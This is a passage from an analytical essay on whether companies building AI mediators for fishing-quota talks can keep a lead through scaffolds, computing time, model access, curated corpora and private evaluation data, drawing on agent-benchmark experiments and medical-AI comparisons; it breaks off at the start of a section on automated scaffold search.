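Suppose a competitor gets the quota mediator's whole scaffold, much as Anthropic's competitors got the code of Claude Code, and connects it to a base model it can rent. If the company uses the same model, the two mediators are nearly the same program, and the company loses any lead that came from the scaffold. If the competitor's model is weaker, the competitor catches up only partway.

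A little notation makes "partway" exact. Let *S*(*M*, *H*) be the score that model *M* achieves in scaffold *H*. The company runs its model *M* in its own scaffold *H*, while the competitor runs another model, *N*, in an ordinary scaffold, *G*. Before the copying, the company leads by *S*(*M*, *H*) − *S*(*N*, *G*). Afterwards it leads by *S*(*M*, *H*) − *S*(*N*, *H*). So the copying has cost it

*S*(*N*, *H*) − *S*(*N*, *G*),

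which is what the scaffold adds to the competitor's model. A company usually knows only what the scaffold adds to its own.

Researchers measure such differences by changing either the scaffold or the model while keeping the other fixed. The experiments below mostly concern programming and other computer work, where software can mark the answers. Software can't do this for questions about fishing quotas.

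### Changing one part at a time

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026) that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, provided the models are about equally capable. They take their most striking figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models through shared tests. On a small set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with the HAL Generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% between the same scaffolds, and the older o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points.

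They also ran their own experiment, testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model attempted the tasks in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold did little more than pass text between the model and its tools. The improved one compressed the model's context and retried failed tool calls. The full version also checked each step, detected when the model was stuck in a loop, and could return to an earlier state.

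Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within one scaffold moved it by only 2.5 to 5. In terms of variance, a standard measure of how widely scores are spread, scaffolds mattered 7.8 times as much as models. Each of the three models came first in one of the three scaffolds. (Each score rests on only 200 attempts, so chance could account for some of these reversals.)

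Five months later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result from a similar design. It tested three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%.

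The scaffold accounts for 0.3% of the variance and the model for 2.7%. Both shares are small because the calculation concerns single attempts. About 32% of the variance came from some tasks being harder than others, and most of the rest from chance differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues calculated their ratio of 7.8 from average scores, where most of this noise cancels out. The same formula applied to the averages from SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives about 0.22, so the two experiments disagree even when the ratio is calculated the same way.

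| Model, held fixed | Source | Scaffolds compared | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL, cited by Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 34% | 68% | 34 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 52.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| Inkling | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |
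| Kimi K3 | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | about 1 |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and included a scaffold they had stripped down. Both choices make scaffolds look more important. Without the stripped-down scaffold, their ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that programmers use, but one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the other two, which makes models look more important. Without Inkling, their ratio rises from 0.22 to about 0.8, although the remaining scores are so close that chance affects this figure a good deal. With both exclusions, the two ratios differ by a factor of four instead of thirty-five.

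HAL's 34-point gap is probably also due in part to a poor match between scaffold and task. SWE-Agent was designed for software work, while HAL Generalist, as its name suggests, is meant for many kinds of task. A competitor that moved from a general scaffold to a specialised one might gain that much, but one that already has a decent specialised scaffold should expect to gain far less from copying a slightly better one.

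The choice of tasks also matters. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved at least 95% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could improve their results only slightly. On the benchmark's harder set of 51 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 depending on the scaffold, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32. The scaffold still made little difference to the two stronger models, so easy tasks can't fully explain why they depend on it so little.

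Newer models may need less help from a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself. A scaffold that supplies these abilities adds less to a model that already has them. The table fits this explanation, since the gap is widest for a model from 2025, smaller for the models of spring 2026, and nearly absent for the later Kimi and GLM models. But the tasks and scaffolds also changed, so the trend could have other causes. A later section covers what happens when a new model overtakes a scaffold altogether.

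A recent DeepSeek model appears to depend less on its scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports tests of the model in eight scaffold configurations and concludes that its abilities "transfer well". Its scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on one programming benchmark, DeepSWE, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on another, Terminal-Bench. These differences are small compared with a 34-point gap, but not negligible. Going by the DeepSWE scores DeepSeek lists for other models, V4.1-Flash with its best scaffold narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but with its worst it lost to Kimi K3.

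A scaffold can be secret, complicated and expensive without giving much of an advantage in accuracy. The scaffold that did best on DeepSWE was mini-SWE, the same free, open-source program that Dan and colleagues used, which its makers advertise as a hundred lines long. Claude Code scored 69.8% and OpenAI's Codex 65.6%. On this evidence, a DeepSeek user who had obtained Anthropic's half a million lines of leaked code would have done better with mini-SWE. This is only a rough guide to what the leaked code was worth, because DeepSeek tested version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, which came long after the leaked 2.1.88.

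A scaffold may still save money. Providers charge for models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while its success rate was only 1.5 points lower in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold, so the saving depends on the model. Halving the bill is a considerable advantage for a company that sells thousands of answers a day, but a competitor who copies the scaffold and uses a suitable model gets the same saving.

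### Does a copied scaffold work with another model?

If the company tuned its scaffold to one model's behaviour, a competitor with a different model might gain nothing from copying it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoHarness* using Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve long sequences of commands on a computer. Their system automatically searches for a better scaffold by running the current version on practice tasks, recording which part seems to have caused each failure, and using the growing record to propose changes. The search raised GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate from 72.2% to 80.6%. They then gave the resulting scaffold to six other models without tuning it again.

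All six models improved, by an average of 9.8 points. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex barely changes that average. The table below treats GPT-5.3-Codex with the tuned scaffold as the owner's system. In each row, a competitor starts with a different model in its usual setup and then copies the scaffold.

| Competitor's model | Its score before copying | Its score after copying | Owner's lead before | Owner's lead after | Share of the lead lost |
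|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (the same model) | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 | 0 | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 30.6 | 7.3 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 19.5 | 11.2 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 47.3 | 36.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.4% | 52.8% | 36.2 | 27.8 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 27.6 | 22.3 | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 30.6 | 26.8 | 12% |

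Most of these competitors would still have been well behind. GLM-5 is the exception, but its starting score could not have predicted this, since GPT-4.1 also began at 50% and gained hardly anything. The percentages are also much less precise than they look, because the test had only 18 tasks, each worth more than five percentage points. The researchers reported no margins of error.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 300 tasks from GAIA2, a simulated smartphone on which the system does errands for its user. Its method also improves a scaffold automatically. A coding agent looks for the cause of failed attempts and edits the prompts, tools or control code. It then tests the new version on the same tasks and, if the results improve, on a separate set. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold raised the success rate from 53.0% to 62.0%. With the smaller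 Claude Haiku 4.5, the same scaffold raised it from 30.0% to 35.6%, so a bit more than half of the gain carried over. Both models come from Anthropic, which may have made the scaffold easier to transfer.

A competitor using Haiku would have cut the owner's lead from 32 points to 26.4 by copying the scaffold. If it had kept the ordinary scaffold and switched to Opus, it would have cut the lead to 9. When the models differ that much, renting the better model narrows the lead far more than stealing the better scaffold.

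Copying a scaffold can also make a model perform worse. In one version of the experiment, Park and colleagues turned off the steps that check whether a change helps beyond the tasks that prompted it. The resulting scaffold lowered Haiku's success rate to 26.9%, below its starting point, and also made Opus worse. Someone who copied that scaffold would have got fixes for problems that other users did not have.

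Scaffolds carry over less reliably to other kinds of work. Huang and colleagues took scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks and tested them on six others with the same model. The one tuned on computer commands raised a programming score from 70.6% to 76.5% but left the score on a legal benchmark almost unchanged. The one tuned on financial analysis added less than a point to the legal score and nothing to the programming score. By analogy, the mackerel scaffold should be worth more to a competitor in herring than to one in family law.

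These experiments also show that a competitor may not need to copy the scaffold at all. AutoSaddler found its scaffold after about 1,000 trial runs and 39 proposed changes. The changes cost about $570 in model fees, though the trial runs would have cost a good deal more. A competitor with a suitable set of graded tasks could do the same search. A later section discusses whether a company can keep those tasks to itself.

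The memory that keeps each delegation's secrets apart in a mediator's scaffold would barely affect the results of a test of this kind, because it adds nothing to the average quality of the proposals. It matters because a single leak could reveal to Norway what Iceland would settle for. This could happen in a competitor's copy if its model handles the instructions slightly differently. A competitor who copies the scaffold therefore still has to find out whether it is safe with the new model, which may take longer than the copying.

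### Scaffolds that depend on the provider

Some scaffolds use services that only the model's provider offers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. These features control what the model keeps in view as a task grows longer, and what is shortened or dropped.

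The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), overstates the result, since Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's features. But the 37-point gap is larger than the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Astra is one of the most capable models available. This counts against the idea that stronger models make scaffolds irrelevant. The gap may be larger simply because long puzzles with unfamiliar rules demand more of a system's memory than bug reports do.

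A competitor could copy the harness code, but code that calls OpenAI's features does nothing useful with another company's model. The competitor would have to build equivalents, and the two scores don't measure how well those would work or how much they would help a different model. Anyone who rents Astra with the features gets the same benefit, so the features give OpenAI a lead over other model developers but don't give its customers a lead over one another. If the mediator's company built its product on such features, it would gain an advantage only over competitors using other models, and it would find it harder to leave OpenAI.

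### Computing time

Copying a scaffold does not provide the computers needed to run it. This matters most for ensembles, which run a model many times on one problem and combine the results or choose among them. The mediator might have forty copies of the model each draft a division of the catch, and five more criticise every draft, each from one delegation's standpoint. The instructions for this fit on a page, but running it every autumn takes computing time for every copy, and computing time is a rival good.

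DeepSeek's researchers measured the effect of the extra time. They had V4.1-Flash write whole programs, either alone or as the leader of a team of copies that divided up the work and sent one another messages. With a limit of one hour, the team succeeded in 13.6% of attempts and the single agent in 12.8%. With eight hours, the team reached 30.0% and the single agent 20.4%. A competitor who copied the team's design but could run it for only an hour would have gained less than one percentage point.

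These results are preliminary. The runs were limited by hours rather than by total computing, and a team does more work per hour than one agent, so part of the team's advantage may come from extra computing. DeepSeek also trained the model for teamwork, with a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a competitor who put another model into the same scaffold would lack that training.

Computing time matters even without a team. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also describes a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Raising it from 25 to the maximum of 100 increased the DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%, but required about two and a half times as much output. That 8.2-point gain is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst of the eight scaffolds. A competitor with a mediocre scaffold might therefore match one with an excellent scaffold by spending more on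 computing.

Computing time protects a lead only while others cannot afford or obtain it. Extra spending on it also brings diminishing returns. The team's success rate peaked at eight hours, although some runs had twelve, and the last increase in thinking time made the agents' work much longer for only marginal gains. For coordination uses, the more likely difficulty is paying for computing time. A mediator for five fishing states may be better designed than a well-funded trading firm's system and still get fewer hours. This is presumably why Forethought wants AI companies and governments to set some computing time aside.

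### Access to the base model

A copier also needs permission to use the model, as does the original company, and the model's provider can withdraw it. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, a specialised system that has relied partly on rented models. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models that compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

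That is eleven weeks' notice. The cutoff had not yet happened in October, so the case shows what a provider is prepared to announce, but not yet how a cutoff affects a product. Cursor's new owner has every line of the scaffold, but Cursor stands to lose *S*(*M*, *H*) for every OpenAI model *M*. It can put other models into the same scaffold, and the experiments above suggest that this might preserve most of the scaffold's benefit or only a fraction of it, depending on the replacement.

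For the mediator's company, this makes the base model the least secure part of the system, even though it is the part that competitors find hardest to copy. The developer controls who can use the model and can withhold it from the company too. A long contract would help, as would keeping the scaffold working with a second model, preferably one whose weights the company has downloaded, since no provider can recall those. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4.1-Flash, for instance, though running a model with more than 550 billion parameters takes a lot of hardware.

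The two kinds of lead can be lost separately here too. If the developer cuts off one company, a competitor that still has access can take over its customers, and the states may hardly notice. If the developer cuts off every mediator that depends on its model, and the notice period ends halfway through the autumn talks, there may be no checks on landings when the season opens, while a skipper who forges logbooks with a downloaded model could carry on.

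## Do curated corpora give an advantage that rivals cannot reproduce?

If the base model's developer cut off the quota mediator's access, the company would still have its annotated quota agreements and cleaned catch records. Sellers of specialised AI often describe such a curated corpus as the part that competitors can't match. This combines two claims, that the company can keep the corpus from others and that the corpus makes the system better, and either can be true without the other. Some of the company's secret data, such as its canteen receipts, wouldn't help the system divide a mackerel stock. The treaty that created the fishery is indispensable for that task, but anyone can obtain it.

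"Better" also needs a comparison. Keep the scaffold fixed, and let *S*(*M*, *C*) be the score of model *M* with corpus *C*. Let *P* be the best collection that a competitor could assemble from public sources. The advantage of owning the corpus is then

*S*(*M*, *C*) − *S*(*M*, *P*).

When a company demonstrates its product with and without its curated corpus, it measures the corpus's total contribution to the product. That is usually larger than the company's advantage over a competitor, who would use a substitute corpus rather than none.

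### Training and retrieval

A corpus enters an AI system through either training or retrieval. In training, a developer uses the documents to adjust the model's weights. In retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the documents stay in a database. Software searches the database for the passages most relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question.

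Training a model on a corpus can expose parts of the corpus through the weights. The weights contain no readable copy of the documents, but researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce parts of their training data word for word, particularly passages that occurred many times. Anyone who obtains the weights can try this as often as they like. A company that rents its model must also give the documents to the model's developer for training, and it can't easily remove a document from the model afterwards.

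With retrieval, the company can correct or delete a record in a minute, and someone who steals the weights gets none of the corpus. But the model reads the exact text each time, so a persistent user may get it to quote that text, just as users get chatbots to reveal their system prompts. A product that cites its sources also shows every user which documents matter. Retrieval still suits the mediator better than training on the documents, because the software can limit each search to what the delegation asking may see, while a model trained on every delegation's secrets would have all of them in its weights whichever delegation was asking.

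The benefit of a curated corpus can be narrow, whether a model is trained on it or given it in context. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a medical test built from real requests for specialist advice, with some cases published and others kept private. For a 2026 revision, the researchers put the published cases into the context of Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on them. Both models then handled the published cases almost perfectly, but neither did so on the private ones. The researchers were testing whether they could detect cheating, but their result also suggests that a corpus can help a model answer the questions it covers without helping much with new ones.

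### Medical libraries against general models

Medicine offers the best evidence on what a specialised library is worth. OpenEvidence (2026) says that it grounds every answer in the peer-reviewed medical literature and that this is why doctors trust it. Competitors can read much of that literature too, and journals can license the rest to them unless a contract forbids it. By contrast, UpToDate Expert AI draws on UpToDate, a reference work that physicians write and hospitals pay for. Its publisher owns the text and can refuse to share it.

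*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, compared both products with the general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and an extra test.

The systems answered 500 MedQA questions, which imitate the American medical licensing exam, and 500 items from HealthBench, a collection in which AI graders mark answers against physicians' criteria. The extra test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve American physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve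 rated each answer. For this test the team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports the final scores:

| System | MedQA (correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real clinical queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
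| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models won all three tests. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, but on HealthBench every general model beat every clinical tool by more than 14 points. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The free summary in Google's search results did about as well as the specialised products.

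### What the reviewers objected to

The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the authors added the real clinical queries in response to criticism. One reviewer complained that OpenAI had made HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and that another OpenAI model had come first. The authors replaced the single grader with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and added the blinded physicians. The reviewer pointed out that the models on the panel were still grading a comparison that included them. The authors agreed and told readers to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence.

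Both reviewers also worried that general models had seen the public test questions in training. The team could not rule this out, but replied that the clinicians' queries had never been published and that the systems ranked in the same order on them. The second reviewer added that such tests partly measure how new a model is. The dates support this, since the team ran the public tests on the clinical tools between September and November 2025, but on the general models in February 2026. It ran the clinicians' queries on every system in February.

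Another objection was that the team had typed questions to the clinical tools into a browser but had reached the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. A browser version may shorten answers or add hidden instructions. The team replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. Results from Wu and colleagues give the objection some support. They entered a subset of their cases by hand into various clinical products, and wherever they also had API scores, the scores from manual entry were lower, although they ran the two kinds of test on different dates.

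The reviewer also suggested giving all the answers a similar length or format. The study left them unchanged because doctors have to read the answers as they come. This is reasonable in a test of products, but it makes the study less informative about libraries. OpenEvidence got its lowest mark, 2.84, for clarity, and the study concluded that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge." In their optional notes on poor answers, raters reported four factual errors by OpenEvidence and three each by GPT-5.2 and Claude, but 13 of their 18 complaints about disorganised answers concerned OpenEvidence, a problem no library can fix. OpenEvidence also drew 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety-critical information, which is harder to blame on style.

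UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' queries, compared with 1–3% for the general models. A system restricted to one library may have to refuse when the library doesn't cover a question, though caution about liability could also explain the refusals. They may have lowered UpToDate's score a great deal. If every refusal got the lowest mark on every scale, its other answers averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's.

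OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked it for an API to power a competing in-house system, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Eric Oermann, the NYU neurosurgeon who led the work, stood by the results and said the researchers had made the required disclosures. UpToDate's owner called the sample small and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers had released only some of the clinicians' questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, found the comparison on real queries the most compelling part but thought such ratings favour fluent, conversational models.

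### The opposite result

A second study in the same month found OpenEvidence ahead. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and had other physicians, matched by specialty, compare unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on the quality of sources. On HealthBench questions, its accuracy lead shrank to 14.1 points.

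OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, though the researchers had no affiliation with the company and had agreed the plan with it beforehand. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

The lead in source quality may be a direct effect of a good library, but the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations, so they were judging how well sourced an answer sounded. A separate group that saw the citations gave broadly similar ratings, though citations may reveal which product wrote the answer.

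Each study took its questions from users of one of the tools it compared, and doctors may not ask every tool the same things. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of Wu's co-authors, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, the NYU questions called more for reasoning and Feng's more for look-ups. A curated library should help much more with look-ups.

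Wu and colleagues tested four clinical retrieval tools on cases from neither product. The tools made the fewest potentially severe errors and, as a group, beat the four best general models, but the study found no statistically significant difference among the four tools. Carefully selecting medical sources may therefore improve a clinical tool without giving its owner a lead over rivals, because several companies can make a good enough selection.

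### What this says about exclusive content

None of these studies tested the same model with and without an exclusive library. Let *N* be the model behind a clinical tool and *C* its library, and let *M* be a general model that uses public material *P*. The difference in their scores has two parts:

*S*(*N*, *C*) − *S*(*M*, *P*) = [*S*(*N*, *C*) − *S*(*N*, *P*)] + [*S*(*N*, *P*) − *S*(*M*, *P*)].

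The first bracket is what the library adds, and the second is the difference between the models, including their scaffolds. The studies measured only the sum of the two. On the clinicians' queries, OpenEvidence scored 0.38 below Gemini. A library that adds 0.2 points to a model 0.58 points worse would produce that result, and so would a library that adds nothing to a model 0.38 points worse. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that neither company discloses its base model or training, so nobody outside the companies can separate the two effects.

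*P* was also far from empty, because both the NYU team and Feng's let the general models search the web. They were comparing selected sources with everything a model could find for itself. The *Nature Medicine* result shows that owning a respected library was not enough to put UpToDate's whole product ahead of general models with web search. It leaves open whether Gemini would have done better still with UpToDate's library, and it does not cover records that no search engine can reach.

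Exam questions are now too easy to show whether a curated corpus gives a model an advantage. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports the company's own tests of its newest model, Darwin, which answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. The three general models in the comparison, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, missed about six questions at most.

The case for an exclusive corpus is stronger when the corpus records how one institution works. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a small language model trained to sort patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. It did better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model some seventy times its size, and HuatuoGPT-II, which had extensive medical training. The larger models had more medical knowledge but had not been trained on how this hospital classifies requests, such as those for repeat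 prescriptions. However, the comparison favoured the small model because the larger ones were given no examples, and neither was close to the best models of 2026. A leading model with the hospital's rules in its prompt might have matched the small model.

The NYU researchers similarly suggested that hospitals develop models on their own data and use general models alongside them. Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, dismissed their study as obsolete on publication and argued that access to patients' electronic records will matter more than accuracy in deciding which medical AI doctors use. Those records contain information that journals don't, such as a patient's potassium level this morning.

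Training on a specialised corpus can also save money without improving on the best models. In tests of medical image analysis, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma beat much larger general models, and that its smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive competitor. On questions about HIV care, by contrast, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. The models also differed in age and size, so the paper cautions against concluding that medical training is useless.

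### Substitutes and diminishing returns

A competitor can match a curated corpus with different documents, as long as they teach a model the same things. For example, the text of old fishing quota agreements is public, and a competitor can use a general model to draft notes on which clauses failed, based on decades of fisheries reports. The notes will contain mistakes, but an expert can correct them much faster than write them from scratch. Sometimes a competitor can also buy the company that owns the corpus, as Doximity did when it acquired Pathway and its medical dataset.

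More data also helps less and less. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs. If *N* is now the number of a model's parameters and *D* the amount of training text, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *E* is the error that no model can avoid and the other letters are constants. They estimated β at about 0.28. Doubling the text therefore shrinks the last term by only 18%, and halving that term takes about twelve times as much text. A competitor with half the data is left with a data term about a fifth larger. The formula describes general models trained from scratch, so the numbers won't carry over to a few thousand annotated treaties, but the flattening curve probably will.

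Web search provides evidence from a real market, where companies have long argued about whether Google is better because it sees more queries. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, varied how much data a small search engine had while keeping its algorithm the same. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, except mainly on rare searches, where it had few earlier users to learn from. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated that if Microsoft's Bing received Google's query and click data, its market share would rise only slightly. This is compatible with the first study, since Microsoft already has a great deal of such data.

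On this evidence, returns from more data diminish separately for each kind of question. A search engine learns almost nothing from the millionth weather search. The mackerel states have held forty rounds of talks in forty years, but perhaps only three involved a sudden collapse of the stock, so the mediator would learn a lot from a fourth. Coordination problems often resemble rare searches, so a small collection of the right cases can stay valuable long after more ordinary text has stopped helping.

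### Distillation

A competitor can also learn from a corpus indirectly through distillation, which means training its own model on another system's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic is an interested party, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the copied answers improved anyone's model.

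Distillation copies the behaviour a system learned from a corpus, without requiring access to the corpus. Suppose the mediator has learned from the company's notes never to propose quotas that carry over from one year to the next. If a competitor trains a model on a few thousand of the mediator's proposals, none of which contain such a clause, that model will probably avoid the clause too. But the competitor won't learn which state cheated under the carry-over rule in 1998 unless that fact appears in the mediator's output.

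The amount of data that leaks therefore depends on how the system answers. A legal assistant that quotes its sources can reveal a paragraph with each reply. A verification system that reports only whether a declared fishing catch fits the records reveals at most one bit per answer, the information in a yes or no. A thousand such answers reveal at most a thousand bits, about a sentence or two of plain text at one byte per letter. Someone might still use them to learn what passes inspection, but could not rebuild the records from them.

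### When a court orders sharing

A government can end a company's exclusive hold on data. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered the company to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. He left out advertising data and granted less than the Justice Department had asked for. Google appealed in January 2026.

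Allcott's estimate suggests that such an order may do little for a competitor as large as Microsoft, while the experiment by Klein and colleagues suggests that a small search engine could gain more. The order also depended on a finding of illegal monopoly, which a company with one mackerel fishery has no reason to expect. The five states that are its clients can achieve the same thing more simply by requiring the company, when they renew the contract, to give any successor the records it has built up in their service.

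### Treaties, awards, inspections and sensors

The records that a coordination system could use differ both in who can withhold them and in what a competitor could use instead.

| Records | Who can withhold them | Nearest public substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published treaties | Nobody | The same texts | Private notes on how clauses worked |
| Confidential arbitral awards | The parties and the arbitral institution | Published awards and court judgments | Ordinary disputes that nobody publicised |
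| Inspection records | The inspectorate and the inspected state | Summary reports | Anomalies and their eventual explanations |
| Sensor data | Whoever runs the sensor | Satellite images, ships' position signals | Readings from inside closed sites |

Treaties are the closest equivalent to the medical literature. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, so general models have probably read thousands. A company's treaty database therefore offers only convenience, unless it includes annotations. Those could give the company a lead, but only where they record something that delegates have not also told journalists.

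Confidential awards are harder to replace because they show what tribunals usually decide. A general model can learn how arbitrators reason from published awards, but these are an unrepresentative sample of outcomes, since many involve a government or a losing party who went to court. A model trained only on them may be badly wrong about what a tribunal would grant a subcontractor over a late delivery of windows. An institution with thousands of unpublished awards can correct this, and the American Arbitration Association has trained an AI arbitrator on its own awards, as a later section describes. Given the evidence about diminishing returns, however, a competitor with a few hundred similar awards might do nearly as well.

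Sensor data vary most in how easily a rival can reproduce them. Seismometers around the world record a large underground explosion, and many of their readings are public. Commercial satellites photograph harbours, and most large ships broadcast their positions, though a crew can switch the transmitter off. Exclusive access to one more satellite would therefore give a provider only a modest advantage. Rivals have no substitute for a camera inside an enrichment plant or for the tracking device that a fisheries ministry requires on each boat. Past readings are also impossible to replace, because a sensor installed today can't record earlier events.

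Inspection records are the most likely to hold facts that no general model could learn elsewhere. For example, an inspector might find that a plant's declared stock of nuclear material is two kilograms short, and a follow-up months later might show that a scale was faulty. Textbooks cover the physics of scales, but only the file records how often this plant's scales fail and what the paperwork looked like when the explanation was less innocent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, must keep such information confidential under its agreements with states. As with the hospital's triage categories, a more capable general model may reason better about the file once it has it, but it can't guess the contents.

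Sensor readings are much more useful when combined with these outcomes. Ten years of vessel tracks show where boats slowed down, and adding the results of boardings shows which of those boats were fishing illegally and which had engine trouble. A skipper could also learn from the combined data what inspectors tend to overlook, so secrecy may serve both leads here, as with the raw catch records.

The mediator's company controls few of these records. The landing reports and vessel tracks belong to the ministries, which could send them to a second mediator in an afternoon. The company could withhold its notes on failed clauses, but the best of these began as remarks by delegates, who can repeat them to the next mediator they hire.

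## Can private evaluation data sustain a lead?

The mediator's company controls its evaluation data more firmly than its records of past talks, because no ministry owns the sixty old disputes that retired negotiators graded for the company, and no delegation needs to see them. The company can use these disputes to develop new prompts as well as to compare this week's mediator with last week's. The automatic searches behind MemoHarness and AutoSaddler relied on such cases, so a company that loses its prompts but keeps its cases can soon produce new prompts.

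### How an automated search works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a search with few moving parts.

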